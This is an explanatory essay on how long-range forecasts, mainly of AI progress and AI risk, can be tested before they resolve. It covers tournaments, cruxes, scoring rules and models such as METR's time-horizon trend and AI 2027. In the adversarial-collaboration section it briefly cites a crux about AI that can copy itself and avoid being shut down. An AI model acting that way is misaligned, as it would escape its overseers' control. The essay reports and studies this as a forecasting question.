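| Expects a lot of change | 0.058 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster scores better on the two-year test because little changes in two years, but she scores worse on the long-range test. If every forecaster in a study shared her habit of predicting little change, ranking them by their short-range scores would never reveal it.

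The largest trial of this method is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war and "superforecasters," people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 and 1 percent. The groups differed most about AI.

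By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due, and the Institute graded them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
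| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but all four results reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four. The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Experts also expected twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both expected far too much. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better forecasts on AI may not mean they understood it better.

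Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a no-change forecast or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the trend forecast.

The Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. This is only weak evidence that short-range skill is irrelevant, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. But the result means nobody can yet use these scores to judge whose view of 2100 is better.

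Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassment would be far off. It also fits people who sincerely believe that the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet. Short-range questions can't separate the two explanations, because both predict ordinary short-range forecasts.

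### Recent forecasts about AI

The Institute now surveys experts more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. Most of the panel's questions are still open, but the outcomes of two questions about 2026 already have a known minimum.

| Question | Asked | Median expert forecast for 2026 | Already reached |
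|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% |
| Longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The first miss is smaller than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median forecast of 33 percent for the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. It solved five problems, while the experts had in effect predicted two. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

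The second forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model achieved most of that increase in under three weeks. The year-end figure can only match or exceed Mythos's result, so the experts' forecast was probably too low again.

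People who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
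| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmarks track progress toward such AI, and grading their benchmark forecasts doesn't settle that question.

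### Early events that should change a forecast

Instead of picking short-range questions for convenience, researchers can look for the ones that bear most on the long-range forecast. They ask for the forecast twice, once on the assumption that some early event happens and once on the assumption that it doesn't. If $F$ is the distant outcome and $E$ the early event, the answers should satisfy

$$P(F)=P(E)\,P(F\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(F\mid\text{not }E).$$

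Suppose the fusion analyst gives a 60 percent chance that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2060, and her rival gives 10 percent. The early event is that a fusion plant sells power to the public by 2032, which she thinks is 50 percent likely and he thinks is 10 percent likely.

| | Analyst | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast today | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| If a plant sells power by 2032 | 80% | 37% | 43 points |
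| If no plant does | 40% | 7% | 33 points |

Her probabilities imply that the gap will shrink to 38 points on average, and his imply that it will shrink to 34, so this is a good question for them to watch. Researchers call such questions cruxes.

Most questions are much less useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of data and code, an imaginary forecaster named Eve puts the chance of an AI disaster at 3 percent. She would still say 3 percent after a deadly cyberattack, so she would learn nothing about the disaster from an attack. Forecasters also learn little from an event that everyone expects. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little if AI beat humans at day-long research tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. But if AI did better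 than human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be close, at 20.5 and 18 percent.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, they read, argued and proposed cruxes. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

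At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 percent among the worried participants and 0.10 percent among the skeptics. At the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

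One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even a top crux to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the median pair. In the fusion example, the share was about a quarter.

This seems to be because they mostly disagreed about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

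It is not unusual for beliefs to change little in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that it was complicated.

Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that the forecaster's "if" answers are untested too. The analyst and her rival might both overrate what a first plant proves, in which case their forecasts would converge after 2032 and both be more wrong than before. The analyst might also fail to change her mind in the way she had promised, though people can check that in 2032.

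### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Few people will work hard today for a bonus that depends on what happens in 2060. Reciprocal scoring instead pays forecasters now for predicting another group's median forecast. If an analyst forecasting fusion thinks the other group is competent and trying to be right, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth. She and the other group therefore both have a reason to study fusion carefully.

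Karger, Monrad, Mellers and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the payments make people work harder, but it comes from short-range questions, where diligent people can find useful information.

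The method also discourages dissent. If the analyst believes 40 percent but expects the other group to say 20, she loses 0.04 on a squared-error score by being honest. Everyone could also get a perfect score by giving the same forecast, whether it was 5 percent or 50.

Even when forecasters report honestly, their forecasts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose two groups of 50 people have all read the same overoptimistic report, which raises every forecast by 10 percentage points. Each person also makes an individual error, typically of another 10 points. The individual errors mostly cancel within each group, so the two medians will usually be within 2 or 3 points of each other, but both will be about 10 points too high.

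The 2022 tournament paid bonuses partly for predicting other participants' forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower risks of catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasts. A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so someone whose own forecast is near the median will predict the median well. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, as this explanation implies they would.

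### Answers that are more common than people expect

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in *Science* in 2004, rewards honest opinions without favoring the majority. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of her score depends on how good her prediction is. The rest depends on her own answer:

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave this answer}}{\text{typical predicted share}}$$

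An answer scores well if it is more common than the geometric mean of people's predictions, even if only a minority gave it.

The incentive comes from what an opinion implies about other people's opinions. Suppose the evidence on fusion is either encouraging, in which case 60 percent of people who study it will believe in it, or discouraging, in which case 20 percent will. Each case is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has studied the evidence and believes in fusion will think it is probably the encouraging kind, so she predicts that 50 percent of people agree with her. Someone who doesn't believe in fusion predicts that only 33 percent do. If everyone else is honest, their expected scores are:

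| Own view | Score for answering "yes" | Score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in fusion | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Doesn't believe in fusion | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth. Nobody has to know whether fusion will work, and the score never depends on it.

A related method can sometimes find the right answer as well as the honest one, by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy illustrated it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted. Over a large set of such questions, choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote. The method works because some people know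 the answer and know that others don't. Nobody yet knows what will happen in 2060, and if everyone has read the same bad report on fusion, the method will give that report's conclusion.

### A market that its last trader settles

A prediction market normally pays traders once the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that needs no outcome. Traders state their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After each trade, the market has some chance of closing. It then pays nearly all the traders according to how close their forecasts were to the final one.

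The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and adds her own information, so if everyone is honest, her forecast should be the best informed. A trader who gives a false number will, on average, be further from that final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is very close to the best strategy for each trader, as long as the others are honest too. Their proof requires traders to interpret one another's forecasts correctly. If they all overrate the same evidence, the final forecast will include that mistake, and the market will pay most to those who made it.

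The Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel uses a vote differently. In its 2026 survey, the Institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, according to a detailed definition. The median expert put the chance at 80 percent and, if it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. Panelists who vote in 2050 will be judging the AI systems of that year, so the vote doesn't produce a score before the outcome is known. It does settle whether those systems meet the definition, which avoids some of the vagueness that made older forecasts hard to grade.

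### Do the probabilities fit together?

Sometimes a forecaster's own answers are enough to prove that she has made a mistake. Suppose she gives a 30 percent chance that fusion will reach its target by 2050 and, on another page, a 25 percent chance that it will do so by 2060. Anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2060, so the second number can't be lower. If she changed both to 27.5 percent, her total squared error on the two questions would fall whatever happened:

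| When fusion reaches the target | 30% and 25% | 27.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 1.053 | 1.051 |
| Between 2050 and 2060 | 0.653 | 0.601 |
| Not by 2060 | 0.153 | 0.151 |

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any set of probabilities that contradict one another, there is a consistent set with a better Brier score whatever the outcome. A forecaster can therefore improve contradictory forecasts before the outcome is known.

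But it can only be made once. After the contradiction is removed, 27.5 percent for both dates is consistent, but so are 1 and 2 percent, or 90 and 95 percent. A skeptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.12 percent and a worried expert who puts it at 20 percent can both be consistent, so the check gives no reason to prefer either.

Consistency seems to correlate with accuracy when forecasters vary a lot in quality. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked language models sets of logically related questions and measured how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. Models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores on questions that later resolved. Consistency is therefore useful for screening out careless forecasters, but it may be a much weaker sign of accuracy among careful ones. A developer could also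 train a model to be consistent without teaching it anything about the world.

Another way to look for contradictions is to ask the same question in a different format. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that members of the public gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages, which is like moving from 5 percent to 1 in 20 million. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the format probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less. Asking them in both formats would show whether it did, without waiting for 2100.

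Forecasts should also fit together over time. If a forecaster expects to raise her estimate next year, she should raise it now, so she should not be able to predict the direction of her revisions. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. One rise could be a reasonable response to nine months of news. If the average keeps rising in later surveys, the panel is probably reacting too slowly and its current forecast is probably too low.

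## How have models of transformative AI been tested so far?

The expert panelists answered mostly from judgment, but several well-known forecasts of advanced AI come from explicit models. Roodman's model extrapolates world output, while the four below start from the computing power used to train AI systems or the tasks those systems can do. The table shows what people have and haven't been able to check.

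| Model | What people can measure | What has come due | What is still judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Computing prices, spending, efficiency of algorithms | About five years of those inputs | How much computing transformative AI needs |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | The same inputs, and how much AI speeds up research | Some inputs, but nothing on takeoff itself | How quickly AI can take over the rest of research |
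| METR's trend (2025) | The length of software tasks AI can do, up to about 16 hours | Forecasts about a year ahead | How long the trend lasts, and what length matters |
| AI 2027 (2025) | The same lengths, plus revenue and test scores | Predictions for 2025 | The shape of the curve beyond the data |

Forecasters have also revised most of these models' dates, some of them several times. Only later outcomes can show whether those revisions were right.

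### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, using biology as a guide to how much computing it would take. Her method has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs.
2. Turn this into six estimates of the computation needed for training. The lowest comes from what a brain does in a human lifetime and the highest from what evolution did to produce brains. One of the others uses the size of the genome, and three use artificial neural networks.
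3. Give each estimate a weight, by judgment.
4. Forecast how much computation the largest AI project could afford each year.
5. For each year, work out the chance that the project could afford enough.

Step four multiplies three quantities,

$$C=S\times P\times A,$$

where $S$ is spending in dollars, $P$ is the number of operations a dollar buys and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, reports that the six estimates span seventeen orders of magnitude. He gives the 2020 results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, a median of about 2052 and an 80 percent chance by 2100.

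The inputs to step four can now be partly checked. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a recent retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on spending and on computing power per dollar. But she had assumed algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and he puts the actual figure at 200 percent. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy improvements had already been made. She had said this was the input she was least sure of.

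An invented example shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose that rising spending and falling prices together triple the computation developers can afford each year, and that computation, adjusted for better algorithms, has to grow a trillionfold before transformative AI arrives. If algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, the adjusted total grows 3.9-fold a year and the wait is about 20 years. If they improve by 200 percent a year, the total grows ninefold a year and the wait is under 13 years.

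This tests part of the model, and two of the three inputs were roughly right, but steps one to three remain untested. At 3.9-fold growth a year, crossing seventeen orders of magnitude takes 29 years, so the weights on the six estimates can move the date by decades. Nobody can check those weights until someone builds a transformative AI or fails to build one with more than enough computing.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. According to Saks, she raised the hardware estimate about tenfold, gave more weight to the estimates in which transformative AI needs less computing, and changed the definition of the target. She may well have been right, but she didn't follow a rule fixed in advance, so the new date has not passed a test that the old one failed.

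Outcomes in the next few years will provide little evidence for choosing between the two versions. The 2022 version gives a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, and the 2020 version gives roughly 10 percent. The evidence will favor the older version by only 1.06 to 1 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, and the newer one by 1.5 to 1 if it has.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also from Open Philanthropy, adds a feedback loop. As AI improves, it can do more of the research that improves AI. Roughly, the model works like this:

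1. Choose how much effective computing (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) AI would need to do every cognitive task, and how much less it would need to do 20 percent of them.
2. Let effective computing grow as companies spend more and research advances.
3. As it grows, let AI take over a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms.
4. Use the faster research to raise effective computing again, and repeat until AI can do everything.

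The main output is the length of "takeoff," the time from 20 to 100 percent. Saks reports a 25 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than one year, a 50 percent chance of less than three years and an 80 percent chance of less than ten.

A simplified model shows why the last tasks to be automated matter. Suppose AI does its share of research tasks instantly and human researchers spend all their time on the rest. If AI does 20 percent of the work, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50 percent it goes twice as fast, at 90 percent ten times and at 99 percent a hundred times. A forecaster who thinks AI will get stuck at 90 percent for a decade will expect a much slower takeoff than one who thinks it will pass quickly from 90 to 99.

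The model has about 70 parameters, which makes its assumptions easy to inspect but hard to test thoroughly. Seventy parameters form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 sets of three, and Saks notes that the published sensitivity analysis changes only some of the parameters, one at a time. Changing them one at a time would miss the combined effect of several small biases in the same direction, which can multiply.

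No part of the takeoff forecast can be checked yet, because the dates it predicts have not arrived. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that Davidson's model was far off on some key parameters, and that correcting them would move its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. The corrected model is better informed, but its feedback loop is still untested.

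Researchers can in principle test the loop's early stages by measuring how much current AI speeds up their work, but this has proved hard so far. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. More recently, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, and the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The tools had improved by then and the setting was different, but the METR trial is a good reason not to accept such answers without checking them.

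### METR's trend in task length

METR has also produced the forecast with the firmest base in measurement. Its method is:

1. Have skilled people do a set of software tasks, and record how long each task takes them.
2. Have an AI system attempt the same tasks.
3. Fit a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls this the system's time horizon.
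4. Plot the horizons of leading systems by release date and estimate how long they take to double.

If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, then after $t$ days it will be

$$H=H_0\times2^{t/D}.$$

A two-hour horizon means the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, based on only a few systems. In January 2026, with more systems and more tasks, it estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

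A simple test of each rate is to predict the horizon in late November 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The table shows the prediction from that starting point at each rate.

| Doubling time | When METR estimated it | Prediction for late November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (about seven months) | March 2025 | 150 minutes |
| 3.5 months | March 2025 | 355 minutes |
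| 89 days | January 2026 | 500 minutes |

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, measured a time horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that month. The slow prediction falls just outside the interval, and the other two fall inside.

This doesn't count in favor of the 89-day rate, because METR used the 320-minute result to estimate that rate, so the fit is in-sample. It does count somewhat in favor of the 3.5-month rate, since METR had published it eight months earlier. But in March 2025 few people could have known which of the two published rates to use, and a forecaster who keeps both can claim success with whichever turns out better.

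The evidence against the slow rate is also weaker than it looks. All three predictions start from a single system, whose 60-minute horizon is itself uncertain. If its true horizon was 68 minutes or more, the slow prediction would have landed inside the interval. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20 percent. If Claude Opus 4.5's whole interval fell by the full 20 percent, it would start at 136 minutes and include the slow prediction of 150.

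Newer readings are a better test because they arrived after METR had published the 89-day rate. Starting from 320 minutes in late November, the 89-day rate predicts about 9 hours for early February 2026 and 14 hours for the end of March. The 207-day rate predicts about 7 hours and 8 hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Progress was therefore at least as fast as the 89-day rate, and by the end of March the horizon was about twice what the 207-day rate predicted. These are only two readings, with wide margins of error, and they test the rates only a few months ahead. Together with November's reading, though, they are fairly strong evidence against the 207-day rate for this period.

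The test will be hard to continue without longer tasks. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. If the horizon was 16 hours in late March and kept doubling every 89 days, it would have passed 40 hours, a working week, in July. If it doubled every 207 days, it would reach 40 hours around the end of the year. Those dates are far enough apart to make a useful test.

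According to Saks, when METR checked its measurement by expanding the set of tasks by a third and retesting the same systems, the long-run doubling rate held and most of the intervals narrowed. This is good evidence that the horizon is a stable quantity for software tasks of this kind. It does not show how well a long horizon on tidy test problems carries over to a company's real work, or what horizon would make AI transformative.

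### AI 2027 and the choice of curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story drew on a timelines model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

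The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend, using the task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time:

1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose ten years.
3. Let the horizon double, taking 4.5 months the first time. In some runs, every doubling takes equally long. In others, each takes 10 percent less time than the one before.
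4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up research along the way.
6. Repeat many times with randomly varied inputs, to get a range of dates.

A blogger and physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique in June 2025. His main target was the curve in step three whose doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each takes 10 percent less than the last, $n$ doublings take

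$$T\times\frac{1-0.9^n}{0.1}$$

months in total. However large $n$ is, this can't exceed $10T$, or 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity before the end of 2029 wherever it starts. The next table shows the number of months needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, before steps four and five.

| Change in each doubling time | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
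|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This delays the forecast by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only four months if each doubling takes 15 percent less time than the last. The curve with shrinking doubling times can also make almost any starting point irrelevant. With a 10 percent reduction per doubling, starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds in 2025 instead of 15 minutes would delay reaching Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months. Yet the original model used 10 percent in every run with this curve, with no allowance for error in that figure.

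titotal also showed that very different curves fit METR's past data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while another gave a horizon of a few months at that date. In all he drew six, which put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. And when he ran the model backward from 2025, it matched neither the horizons METR had measured nor plausible estimates of how much AI had sped up research.

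Titotal had a different objection to the second method, which starts with the date when AI would match the best human score on the RE-Bench research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, but their simulation used dates they had chosen themselves, which differed from the curve's. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" the dates. A reader could easily have mistaken the forecasters' judgment for the output of the fit.

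### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and accepted several of his points. Fixing an error he found in the code for step five would have moved the simpler method's median about nine months later. That fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

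The team also agreed that many curves fit the data, but it defended the curve that speeds up and now thinks it should have given that curve more weight. It argues mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, by METR's definition. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point if AI is going to surpass people at everything. The team also argues that going from one-year to two-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

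The first argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the speedup begins. A curve that bends upward in 2040 would fit it as well as one that bends in 2025. The argument also doesn't justify choosing 10 percent over 5 percent. So titotal's criticism of the specific curve holds even if the team is right about the curve's general direction.

In its reply on backtesting, the team reported that with the error fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better, while the constant curve matched them worse. The team said it "got lucky" with the first result, because it had not run the model backward before publishing. This check takes little effort, and here it would have exposed a nine-month error.

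In December 2025 the team released a successor, the AI Futures Model. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project explains that the original version uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires, then projects the growth of effective compute, including the effect of AI on research. A forecaster still has to choose the time horizon at which AI could replace the engineers.

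The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a subsequent update moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than a steady drift in one direction, but they don't show that mid-2028 is more accurate than late 2029.

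### Grading the predictions for 2025

AI 2027 contained many dated predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario and concluded that progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 the team put the pace at about 75 percent.

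| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent horizon, against the curve on the original graph | On pace | 0.66 times the pace |
| The same, against a typical curve from the model | On pace | 1.04 times the pace |

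The last two rows compare the same measurements with different curves. The graph that the team published with AI 2027 contained an error and was not an output of the model. For the second comparison, the team used a typical curve from the model's runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. That is a reasonable way to find out what the model implied, but readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, which was faster. The measurements are clearly behind the published curve and slightly ahead of the model's.

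Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to decide how to average the results for the fifteen numerical predictions that came due, seven of which were about computing power. The mean pace over all fifteen was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent, but they preferred to average by category so that computing would not dominate. This gave them a worse grade, which is evidence against their having graded themselves leniently.

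*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025. The official grading reports 74.5 percent, possibly because the two count different test settings. The best score when AI 2027 came out was 72 percent, so the system had achieved more than half of the predicted improvement by the first figure and a fifth by the second.

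The least reliable grade is for how much AI speeds up AI research. It put the speed-up well behind the story's prediction, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Both the prediction and the grade started from a number nobody had measured properly.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found most of the story's descriptions of 2025 on pace, such as AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. These descriptions are harder to assess. The two admit that one passage was already true when they wrote it, and a commenter pointed out that "frequently updated" models could be updated monthly or daily. But they marked some descriptions wrong. For example, the leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real lead at zero to two months.

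The most important predictions in AI 2027 are for dates that have not yet arrived. The scenario predicts that by the end of 2026, the leading company will earn $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion, and AI will make AI software research 1.9 times as fast. It predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence later that year. Its authors have said that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts, so a miss in 2027 would count more against the scenario than against those forecasts.

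One prediction for 2026 already looks doubtful. At the story's pace, a typical curve from the original model reaches an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of the year. The best measured horizon by early May was 3.1 hours. To reach 120 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every 45 days, roughly twice as fast as METR's fast trend. In the successor model, a curve that the team drew by hand to represent the same pace reaches about a year by then. The two models' predictions for the same story therefore differ greatly, and METR's current tasks could not reliably measure either horizon.

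### Proposals for better tests

The fullest review of these models is a 2026 RAND Corporation report by Sarma and colleagues, who conclude that the field cannot check its own reliability. No forecast of human-level AI has reached its target date, the standard tests of AI progress stop being useful within a few years, and no outside team has systematically tried to reproduce Cotra's or Davidson's model.

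Sarma and colleagues want independent teams, outside the companies whose progress they are forecasting, to challenge the models' main assumptions, publish how much the results depend on each input and regularly compare predictions with outcomes. They mention that OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a score. They also propose tests with secret or regularly replaced questions, and standard records inside AI companies of how much research AI is doing. These records would be especially useful because they would measure the feedback loop that Davidson's model and AI 2027 both depend on.

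They rate the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, markets and models as a highly robust signal, and the dates themselves as a weak one. These ratings need more caution because they measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict. The forecasters also read each other's work and react to the same new AI systems, so the shifts in surveys, markets and models may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

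Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and people directed, checked and revised it. Its details are still worth checking against their sources. For example, it describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to far superhuman AI, but his headline figure covers the time from 20 to 100 percent automation, so the report's period starts when his ends.

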